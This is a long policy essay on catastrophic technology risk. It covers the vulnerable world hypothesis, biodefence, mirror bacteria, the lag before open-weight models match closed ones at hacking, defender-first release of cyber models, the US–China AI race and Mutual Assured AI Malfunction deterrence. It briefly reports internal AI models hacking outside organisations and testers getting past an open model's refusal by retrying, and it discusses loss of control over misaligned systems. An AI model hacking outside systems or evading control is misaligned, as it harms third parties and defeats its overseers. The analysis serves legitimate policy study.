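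The main difficulty is telling which technologies favour defence, which is also a problem in the theory of the security dilemma. Cleaner indoor air clearly favours defence, because it can't be used to infect anyone. A program that finds software flaws is harder to classify, because defenders can fix the flaws and attackers can exploit them.

### The vulnerable world argument

Bostrom later asked what would happen if a technology arrived that no defence could handle. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on his argument, explains that he compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball is a technology that would by default destroy the civilisation that invented it. Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will eventually produce a black ball, and that devastation is then extremely likely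 unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, police can't reliably prevent crimes that people plan in private, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and at least a few people would use almost any weapon.

He imagined that physicists had found a way to make a nuclear bomb from common materials. In reality, a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that even with this bottleneck, stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy, continual spending and sometimes military confrontation.

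A hypothetical calculation shows how the number of people capable of an attack affects the risk. Suppose a million people could each destroy a city, and one in 100,000 of them tries in any given year. That makes about a hundred attempts in a decade. If defences stop 99 per cent of attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds in that decade is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If only a thousand people had the ability, there would be about one attempt a century, and the chance of a success in any decade would be about 0.1 per cent.

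Bostrom argued that if access can't be limited, the remaining option is to stop people before they act. That might require constant surveillance of everyone and a global authority to ensure that no country opted out. He did not say that governments should build such a system now. A reader's comment on the essay quotes him as saying that the strength of the case is "roughly proportional to the probability" that the hypothesis is true.

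One critique, *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that continued technological development isn't inevitable. The first point matters a good deal because the calculated danger falls in proportion to the number of people who try. But Aum shows that some people do try, and a single success with a black ball would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

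The proposed surveillance also has its own risks. A government that could watch everyone could crush all opposition, and its victims would have nowhere to flee. Harsh surveillance might drive more people to violence. It also would not protect against the people running it. The Soviet Union, for example, watched its citizens closely while secretly building biological weapons.

### Studying a threat by recreating it

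One way for defenders to learn what an attack would be like, as they often want to, is to build the weapon. On 4 September 2001 the New York Times disclosed three secret American projects. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. The Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercial equipment to see whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed, and had run it with harmless organisms. The Pentagon also planned to reproduce a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had modified, to test whether the American vaccine would protect against it.

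The Biological Weapons Convention permits protective work, and American officials said that all three projects qualified. Critics objected that the treaty bans devices for spreading germs as weapons, and that Washington would have been alarmed to find another country building one in secret. The United States had left the projects out of treaty members' annual declarations, and that July it had rejected a draft system of inspections. Foreign governments therefore had to trust that the work was defensive, which is difficult when the same work would help an attacker.

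Biodefence also trains people and gives them access to dangerous organisms. In September 2001 somebody began posting letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory. Ivins died before a trial, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to settle the matter. If the FBI was right, the attacker gained the skill that Aum lacked through his government work on defences.

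A similar dispute concerns civilian research that makes viruses more dangerous. In 2011 two laboratories altered a deadly bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters said the results would help with vaccines and show which changes to watch for in wild viruses. Critics feared the virus might escape or the published method might help an attacker. The American government stopped funding some work of this kind from 2014 to 2017, and President Trump ordered a new halt in 2025 while officials wrote stricter rules. The case for an experiment is weak if defenders could learn the same thing more safely or would not act on the result.

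### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria probably couldn't infect it, so it might spread widely among people, animals and plants. Some of the scientists had hoped to make mirror cells themselves.

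"Confronting risks of mirror life" (2024) estimated that the first mirror bacterium was at least ten years away and would take a large effort by expert laboratories. No group like Aum Shinrikyo could make one by itself. If the few people who could develop the technology decline to, terrorists never get the chance to use it. Restraint therefore works here as a form of denial and doesn't require anyone to trust the terrorists.

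Frisch and Peierls had no such option in 1940, because the theory of the bomb was already public and Germany had physicists who could use it. The mirror-life scientists could publish a warning without much risk, because no reader could yet build a mirror cell. Researchers would also give up little by holding back, because they can make individual mirror molecules for medicines without making a living mirror cell. Scientists still have to agree on which intermediate steps to avoid, and a hostile government with good laboratories could ignore their agreement.

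### The interval before a capability spreads

Restraint by the leading developers gives less lasting protection against AI misuse because, as Barnett warned, the computing power needed to match a given model falls every year. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, distinguishes between limiting the most advanced models and limiting a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. Governments might limit the most advanced models by tracking the largest computing clusters. Toner compares limiting a fixed capability to controlling bombs in a world where each one needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to worry about traces in ordinary soil.

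Toner proposes that defenders use the "adaptation buffer", her term for the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. Defenders can learn from the leading models what attackers will soon be able to do, and prepare for it. Delaying wide release can lengthen the buffer, as can forecasting the capability before any model has it. Toner warns that the buffer may still be too short, for instance if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes existing models much better at hacking.

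Britain's AI Security Institute has measured this interval for hacking. Its testers compared closed models, which customers use through the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model from June 2026, roughly matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The open models' safeguards barely hindered the testers, who got past one model's refusal by trying again a few times. Epoch AI also finds an average gap of four months in general capability since January 2026.

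In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest gains in hacking ability that AISI had seen. If the usual lag between closed and open models held, open models would match them between August and November, but AISI cautioned that its results could not predict this. Kimi K3, an open model released in July, did better than GLM-5.2 but well below the leading models in preliminary British and American tests, according to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*.

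### Giving defenders the model first

Anthropic deliberately used the interval by withholding Mythos Preview from the public and giving it in April to about 50 organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that these partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first month or so. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model.

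The head start over rival companies was brief. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 later in April, and Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) describes it as nearly as good as Mythos at finding and exploiting flaws. In May, OpenAI offered vetted defenders a version with fewer restrictions (*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026). In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing and predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within six to twelve months (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

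By October, Anthropic had counted at least 129,000 verified flaws that the project found between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Repairs have been much slower, at least in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic's public dashboard for that software (2026) listed 37,966 possible flaws by 2 November. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to maintainers, some without outside review, and knew of fixes for 629.

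Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, counted even fewer fixes. He found 217 in Anthropic's public ledger, only 15 of them since September, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, had examined 34 of the 45 reports he received, and 19 of those 34 described no security flaw. By either count of fixes, most of the reported flaws remain open.

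Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of 300 published flaws credited to Anthropic or the project. Defenders may have fixed the others in time, or many may have been of little use to attackers. Early access seems to have worked best for companies like Mozilla, which own their code and pay people to repair it. Volunteers would probably benefit more from extra money and staff for repairs than from another list of flaws.

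Developers also have to decide whom to trust. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) describes how Anthropic began in August to let more customers see what its strongest model found in their code without using the model directly. In October it offered vetted security teams three levels of access to its models. When one of these models was tested on 50 hacking tasks, the safeguards blocked 46 at the most restricted level and none at the next, where the model completed 34, as many as with no safeguards. A hostile user who passed the vetting for that second level would have the model's full hacking ability.

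Biological threats would leave defenders less time than cyber threats. Anthropic said in May that a serious software flaw took two weeks to patch on average, while the first Covid-19 vaccines won approval about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, a record. If open biology models also trail the leaders by four to seven months, defenders would have to start on vaccines and stockpiles before the dangerous capability appears. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei expects that biological risks may soon follow the cyber risks, and wants mandatory testing and a government power to block the release of dangerous models. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes how OpenAI is already giving selected developers its biology model to build tools for screening and early detection.

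## Would a hostile state's lead in AI justify racing?

A group like Aum Shinrikyo could misuse someone else's AI model but could not hope to build the most capable one itself, whereas a large state might. The case for racing against such a state starts from the claim that the first country to build very powerful AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others. Supporters of racing argue that an authoritarian government would abuse that advantage, so a democracy ought to get there first. They also argue that racing makes a democracy more likely to do so and adds less danger than it avoids.

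Someone can accept that the stakes are this high and still oppose racing, either because it would not produce a useful lead or because it would add too much danger.

### The case for racing

Aschenbrenner wrote that superintelligence would bring "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the free world's survival would be at stake (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against racing to AGI*, 2025). American officials made similar claims in 2026. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In September, he said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter" (quoted in *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). He also rejected a pause that month, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Center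 for American Progress, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026).

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a more detailed case by describing two possible outcomes of the competition. In the first, the United States has tightened its controls on chip exports and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models. Those models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China doesn't match a major American advance of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the time to secure their software, set rules for AI and bargain with Beijing from a position of strength.

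In the second scenario, the United States has left the loopholes open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China makes up the difference by putting AI to use faster. Its military hackers get into important infrastructure in most countries, and cheap Chinese models and data centres spread through poorer ones.

Anthropic fears a Chinese lead partly because authoritarian governments have always depended on people to carry out surveillance and repression, and AI could end that dependence. It also argues that a wide American lead would be safer than a close race, in which companies would skimp on testing and governments would hesitate to regulate. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, too, when every team knows the others' abilities, most of the danger comes from close races.

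Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends, because they would hold back its competitors. It also dislikes the word "race", since it expects a continuing contest with no finish line. Most of its recommendations aim to slow China down. That is a separate policy from Bessent's refusal to pause AI development in the United States, and a government could adopt either one without the other.

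### How big a lead would be decisive?

The first country to develop advanced AI may still not dominate its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as numbered levels, where a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Katzke and Futerman add that AI would have to increase military power suddenly, because rivals could match or disrupt gradual progress. It would also have to stop a nuclear-armed rival from retaliating.

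Military strength depends on factories as well as AI models. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, a statement to a Senate subcommittee on behalf of Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) put China's shipbuilding capacity at more than 200 times America's. So even if the United States had the best models, China might be better able to build ships and drones that use its own.

Supporters of racing reply that a small lead might grow quickly once AI systems do much of the research. In Anthropic's account, a company with more computing power can run more experiments and find better methods, and its best models then help build their successors.

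Supporters of racing can also argue that a hostile state's lead would be dangerous even if it didn't result in world domination. If a Chinese company had built a model like Mythos Preview first, China's government would have been the first to use its hacking ability. That is a good reason to want to stay ahead. But this danger is smaller than permanent subjugation, because other countries could still catch up, so it justifies taking smaller risks.

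### How far behind is China?

Using data through December 2025, Epoch AI finds that every leading model since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

Comparisons of test scores make the gap between the US and China look small. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7 per cent, according to Caixin Global (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026)). In October, the state newspaper China Daily reported a gap of about 3 per cent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

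Models with similar test scores can still differ greatly in ability. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published results for its Kimi K3 model on 35 tests. It beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of them, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent in the British and American government tests of hacking, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent. Developers choose which results to publish, so the government tests are better evidence, though they cover only hacking.

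In late 2026, Chinese developers were probably still some months behind overall and further behind at hacking. A pause of a few weeks would not by itself give them the lead, but a pause of a year might.

### What have export controls achieved?

Chhabra called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the "single most significant, controllable factor" in whether China catches up. China has plenty of electricity and skilled engineers, but it can't legally buy the Dutch machines that print the finest circuits. In October 2022 the United States also restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. By late 2025 the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and manufacturers were making perhaps a hundred times as many. Anthropic cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in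 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

The gap in chips is far wider than the gap in models, which Anthropic attributes to loopholes. American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on American chips in Southeast Asia, which export controls allow because they cover the sale of chips but not their remote use. Anthropic also accuses Chinese companies of large-scale "distillation" (training a model on a better model's answers) and of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect those answers.

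Catching up may also be easier than leading. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument that each advance at the frontier takes more computing power than the last, while followers can learn from existing models. If so, closing the loopholes would widen the gap less than Anthropic hopes. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, notes that the performance gap shrank from nine per cent to two in thirteen months, and argues that governments should not give up safety rules for such a brief advantage. These figures have the same weakness as the other percentages, but a seven-month lead is also brief.

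The record doesn't show how much the controls have helped, because Epoch AI's comparison begins after they came into force. Chhabra fairly asks where the United States would be without them, but nobody can answer with confidence. Chinese AI executives do complain that a lack of chips holds them back, and one, quoted by Anthropic, called the effect of supplying American chips to China "huge, really huge".

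Some critics say the controls push China to develop its own chips. Anthropic replies that Beijing was spending heavily on this years before the controls and is still far behind. If the controls work, they weaken the case for haste, because they slow China without requiring American developers to cut corners.

### Does American progress help China?

A faster American programme could also speed up China's, through theft. On a five-level scale of security, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place AI companies at about level two or three, while only level five would stop a determined effort by a major state. If China stole a finished model, it could erase most of the American lead at once, provided it had the chips and skills to use the model.

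In a hypothetical case, American companies are 24 months from a dangerous model, and Chinese companies can copy any American model within seven months of its completion. China gets its copy in 31 months. If the Americans double their pace, they finish in 12 months and China has its copy in 19. The American lead is still seven months, but both governments have a year less to prepare.

A supporter of racing could reply that at double the pace, the United States would make twice as much progress in seven months, which would put it further ahead in ability, and that it could also guard its models better. Racing gains little if China can steal American work, but Katzke and Futerman think that preventing theft would give China more reason to use force.

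Imitation also affects whether the United States could pause without being overtaken. Anthropic reports that distillation is a core part of how Chinese companies keep up. If so, an American pause would soon leave them with less to copy. They could continue developing AI, but overtaking American companies would be harder than Bessent suggested.

### A victory the winner may not control

Katzke and Futerman derive three dangers from the racers' own assumptions: an attack by a frightened rival, loss of control, and a concentration of power.

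They see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war:

- The rival doesn't understand what is at stake, in which case there is no need to race it.
- The leader keeps its progress secret, which is unlikely given all the chips, power and staff it needs.
- The rival still thinks it can win, which means the race is close and leaves no time for caution.

The wide lead that Anthropic considers safest might therefore frighten Beijing most. Anthropic expects an overwhelming lead to deter aggression, and that might be right if the lead threatened China's influence but not its survival. But such a lead would not be decisive, and fear of a decisive lead is the main reason for racing.

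Truman knew that the United States would control any hydrogen bomb it built. AI developers do not have that assurance, because a misaligned system pursues aims they did not intend. If such a system were strong enough to defeat China's armed forces, it could probably defeat America's too, in which case the United States would gain nothing by building it first.

A decisive lead would have to come from very rapid progress, which also makes loss of control more likely because engineers have less time to check whether their methods still work on the new system. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models had hacked outside organisations. These incidents were far less serious than a takeover, but they happened at two of the companies on which an American victory would depend.

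The reply that slowing AI down would also slow safety research is partly right, because researchers need powerful models to study and may need those models' help. But as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, if a race doubles the pace, researchers have half as long to learn from each model before a newer one replaces it. Tests for dangerous behaviour are also of little use to a developer that can't risk stopping when a model fails them.

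Alignment would not remove every danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list other ways AI could lead to catastrophe, including people using an obedient system to seize power. AI might also help armed forces find missile submarines, which would weaken nuclear deterrence.

Anthropic argues that a long lead gives a developer time to be careful. A developer 12 months ahead could spend six months on testing and still be first. But it has to be willing to do so, and Bessent's reason for not pausing, that China won't pause, would apply to a lead of any size.

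The third danger is that the few people in charge of a decisive system would have the same advantage over their own country as over its enemies. Anthropic has good reason to fear what China's government would do with such power, since the authorities in Xinjiang already use facial recognition and biometric data for repression. Katzke and Futerman agree that American dominance would be preferable if the United States stayed democratic, but they doubt that it would after a rushed, secret programme gave a handful of people the power to overrule everyone else. An advocate of racing can fairly say that a country with courts and elections has a better chance of restraining those people. But the relevant comparison is between China's government and the American government that would exist after winning the race.

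### The payoffs

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present their argument as a two-player game. They start with the payoffs they attribute to supporters of racing, then change one estimate at a time.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| A two-sided race is more dangerous than supporters think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
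| The winner may not gain a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Racing is never worse and sometimes better |
| Cooperation and deterrence reduce several dangers | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Stag hunt |

The numbers are meant only to show how each player ranks the outcomes, but they still show that the value of racing alone is the estimate that matters most. Lowering the value of a two-sided race leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma, whereas lowering the value of racing alone can make racing and holding back equally good if the rival holds back. Racing is still better if the rival races, so a government with any doubt about its rival should race.

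Only the last change, raising the value of joint restraint from 3 to 5, produces a stag hunt. It would do so even if the other payoffs stayed at 4, 2 and 0, but a government would then need to be more than two-thirds sure that its rival would hold back. With all the changes, a one-third chance is enough.

The result therefore depends heavily on how much joint restraint is worth. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have in mind verified agreements and shared safety work, but don't estimate how likely governments are to achieve either. Someone who expects only a vague promise that either side could break would keep the figure nearer 3.

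A serious risk of losing control would also produce a stag hunt, because it would lower the value of racing alone below 3. This doesn't depend on such ambitious cooperation. A supporter of racing could object that a country racing alone has no competitor close behind and so has time to be careful. That objection depends on whether the country would use the time that way.

All four rows are also based on the assumption that holding back alone is the worst outcome. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control if the United States builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If those leaders consider a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, they will build superintelligence.

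Suppose instead that the leaders consider losing control worse than a Chinese victory, and that a Chinese system would also have a 10 per cent chance of escaping. If a Chinese victory counts as a loss of 1 and losing control as a loss of *k*, the expected loss is 0.1*k* from building and 0.2 × (0.9 + 0.1*k*) from holding back. Holding back is better when *k* is above 2.25, so leaders who think human extinction is more than about twice as bad as Chinese domination should not build.

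Arthur Compton, who sat on the scientific panel of June 1945, held an extreme form of this view. He recalled fears that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, and said it would have been better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind.

### What does China want?

If the game is a stag hunt, a great deal depends on whether China would hold back. Bessent is certain that it wouldn't.

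China's leaders want to lead in AI. Chhabra cites an April 2025 meeting of the party leadership at which Xi Jinping called on China to "face up to the gap" and "firmly seize the initiative". But a country can want the leading AI industry without racing to build superintelligence. JPMorganChase describes the United States as concentrating on the most advanced models and China as spreading cheaper, "good enough" ones through its own economy and abroad. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, found in 2025 that neither China's public statements nor the available evidence on its investment showed a race to AGI.

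That evidence is not conclusive. China may concentrate on cheap models because it lacks the chips to do anything else. Public statements also would not reveal a secret programme, just as they did not reveal the Soviet biological weapons programme. However, the data centres needed to train a leading model would be harder to hide than a germ laboratory.

In September 2026, Amodei and other American AI executives called for slower development. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, published a response by Qi (2026), *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst quoted there, said that American officials who reject a pause want to preserve their country's dominance, while companies that ask for one want to stop China from catching up, which would make containment the aim of both camps.

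The charge has some basis, since Amodei asked for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation in the same appeal. But someone who sincerely feared losing control of AI might also want those measures, to slow down without being overtaken. Anthropic suspects that Chinese officials call export controls futile because they want to influence American policy.

China's government says it favours cooperation. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to the same debate by condemning "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and calling for open and inclusive development. Xi has said AI must always remain under human control. Before talks with the United States, the state broadcaster CCTV published two principles: the two sides should distinguish security threats from mere technological competition, and Washington should first show that its rules bind its own companies.

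China gives up little by making such statements, especially while it is behind. The Center for American Progress gives a better reason to take them seriously. An uncontrolled AI system could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, and Beijing probably thinks that an American company in a rush is the most likely source of one. If so, Xi would have a selfish interest in restraint on both sides.

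Ma predicted that "no company will actually slow down" and that each only wants the others to. Bessent says much the same about China, and each country's refusal to slow down gives the other more reason to believe that it won't. The Center for American Progress recommended that American officials ask their Chinese counterparts whether they would consider ways of slowing AI development. Before a summit in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said the two governments would share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing these methods, like the incident channel they agreed on in September, doesn't require either country to slow down.

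## Can threats or promises keep an AI race from ending in war?

If neither the United States nor China slows down, one of them may learn that the other is about to deploy an AI system far more powerful than its own. It could accept the deployment, try to negotiate limits on the system's use beforehand, or try to stop the project by threats or force. Governments have responded to nuclear programmes in all three ways. The United States let the Soviet Union build an atomic bomb. It has responded to Iran's programme with sanctions, an agreement in 2015, air strikes in 2025 and, reportedly, sabotage.

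### Why a state might strike first

A state that attacks now because it expects to be too weak later is waging preventive war. Even leaders content with the status quo may attack if they expect a rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage and end their state's independence. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the RAND analyst Karl Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders who expected to lose the race might feel as desperate as Japan's leaders did in 1941, when they started a disastrous war.

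Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government rates the harm from war at 20 and the harm from subjugation at 100, and that an attack would certainly stop the rival's project. Attacking is the better choice if the chance of subjugation is above 20 per cent. That chance depends on whether AI can provide a decisive advantage, whether the rival will get it, and whether the rival would use it to subjugate others. If the government puts these chances at 70, 60 and 50 per cent, the overall chance is 21 per cent, just enough to favour attacking. If an attack had only a 50 per cent chance of stopping the project, the threshold would double to 40 per cent.

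In another chapter of Kreps and colleagues' book, James Fearon thinks the first of those chances is low because AI is unlikely to cancel nuclear deterrence. An attacker would have to disable almost all of a rival's nuclear weapons on the first attempt, without a realistic rehearsal. The rival could use decoys, vary its routines and keep its launch systems off any network.

Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe, so a government might attack to prevent something that was never possible. But he also thinks China may not want to attack. It might let the Americans reach advanced AI first and expect to make better use of it, in which case it would rather spy on American laboratories than destroy them.

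### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each major power would threaten to sabotage any rival project that seemed likely to give its owner control over everyone else.

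In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that states will be tempted to sabotage such projects whether or not anyone plans for it. They think clear threats, agreed procedures and inspections would make the situation less dangerous. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates the prediction that states will behave this way from the recommendation that they should.

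The threats would escalate in stages. States would begin by spying on each other's projects, as they already do. Next would come cyberattacks to spoil a model's training, then covert damage to equipment, and finally open attacks on data centres and their power supply. Early, limited sabotage would also warn the other side and give it time to stop or negotiate.

For this to work, each state has to know roughly how advanced the other's projects are. The projects must also stay vulnerable to disruption, so Hendrycks and his co-authors advise against protecting them too heavily. They suggest building data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. Each state also needs some idea of what would provoke an attack. The main red line they propose is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement. This could quickly turn a small lead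 into an enormous one, or end with nobody in control.

### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The system resembles mutual assured destruction less than its name suggests. Mutual assured destruction was the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What the threat should prevent | A nuclear attack | A rival's completion of a dominant AI system |
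| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the rival finishes the system |
| What the offender loses | Its cities | At first, only its project |
| Whether the offender must know who responded | Usually obvious | No, because anonymous sabotage can also deter |
| How clear the red line is | A nuclear explosion is hard to mistake | AI research advances by degrees |
| Effect of protecting what the other side would attack | Protected missiles make a first strike pointless | Protected data centres weaken the threat |
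| How long it has to last | Indefinitely | Some years, until states can verify limits on AI |

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a formula for the nuclear case. A first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is greater than

[*I* + (1 − *s*)*D*] ÷ *s*,

where *s* is the chance that the strike destroys the other side's weapons, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* is the cost of mounting the strike. If *D* is 1,000 and *I* is 10, the prize has to be worth about 122 when *s* is 90 per cent, and 9,100 when *s* is 10 per cent. Missile submarines keep *s* low, so each side can safely wait. In an AI race that leaves the loser unable to retaliate, waiting is dangerous.

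Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War. Nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to strike first successfully, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to do so. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM works by pre-emption, like American action against Iran's nuclear programme, so critics should not judge it by the standards of retaliation. But the United States and China, unlike Iran, could respond with nuclear weapons.

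### Would the threats work?

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney questioned whether either country could gain a decisive advantage when the two were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answered, as supporters of racing do, that automated research could quickly widen a small lead.

States may also be unable to carry out the threats. Mazarr, Mueller and another RAND colleague argued that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest data centres are hard to bury, company security is lax, and a few suppliers make the best hardware. Delaying one project would be easier than destroying an industry, but a short delay might not be enough.

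The weaknesses that make sabotage possible may also disappear. Companies have good reason to improve their security, if only to stop criminals and foreign spies from stealing their models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, states could threaten them only with missiles, and that this situation would be dangerously unstable. A government that supported MAIM might therefore have to discourage the strongest security and accept a greater risk of theft.

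The RAND analysts also doubted that even a believable threat would deter anyone. A country loses its project whether it gives it up or races and is attacked, so it has little more to lose by racing. Iklé had the same worry about punishments that only restored the old balance. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage would still slow a determined racer, force it to spend money on protection and reveal its intentions, after which others could justify stronger measures. They thereby concede part of the objection, because much of the deterrence would then come from the stronger measures, which are the most likely to start a war.

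Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that states could see enough of each other's work. Chips and data centres are an unreliable guide to progress because a better algorithm can matter as much as hardware. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a capable model trained cheaply. Progress may also come in sudden bursts at any of a dozen or more laboratories. A spy who can measure a rival's progress may also be able to steal the rival's work.

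A state may lose the race if it misses a dangerous project, or start a war if it raises a false alarm. Suppose 10 out of 200 large projects are dangerous, and intelligence agencies recognise nine of them. If the agencies also wrongly suspect a tenth of the 190 harmless projects, 19 of their 28 alarms are false. Each side may also attack because it expects the other to make such a mistake. The result could be what RAND analysts call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

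Hendrycks and Khoja say that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposal includes inspections to improve visibility. They are right about the danger, but a policy of attacking dangerous projects makes each false alarm more harmful. The improvement in visibility depends on inspections that governments have not yet agreed to.

The red line raises similar problems. In *Refining MAIM*, a critique from MIRI, where Barnett works, David Abecassis tests the proposal against the usual conditions for deterrence. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, he thinks an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to react. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves expect it to take months or years. Delaney adds that a country could expand its automated research in small steps, none alarming enough to provoke an attack.

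Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can deter. American generals have suggested, without specifying a threshold, that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on essential infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. This is weak evidence, since rivals may have had other reasons not to try. The example also concerns an attack, which is easier to recognise as hostile than a research project is.

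Delaney roughly estimated a 70 per cent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gave a 60 per cent chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Together, these estimates give about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM would work as a brake. They also imply a 17 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China causes such a delay and the United States refuses to back down. That is a large risk to accept for a one-in-four chance of success, even though it need not mean nuclear war.

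### Could the leader promise not to use its advantage?

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) look for ways the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not engage in "trampling", the paper's term for using AI to threaten another country's survival. They mean restraint in using a decisive advantage, whether or not the United States holds back from building one.

A promise of this kind is much harder to believe than most promises between states. Losses that seem large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made enormously rich and powerful. The country's aims may also change once domination becomes easy, and leaders can't bind their successors, as Jervis pointed out.

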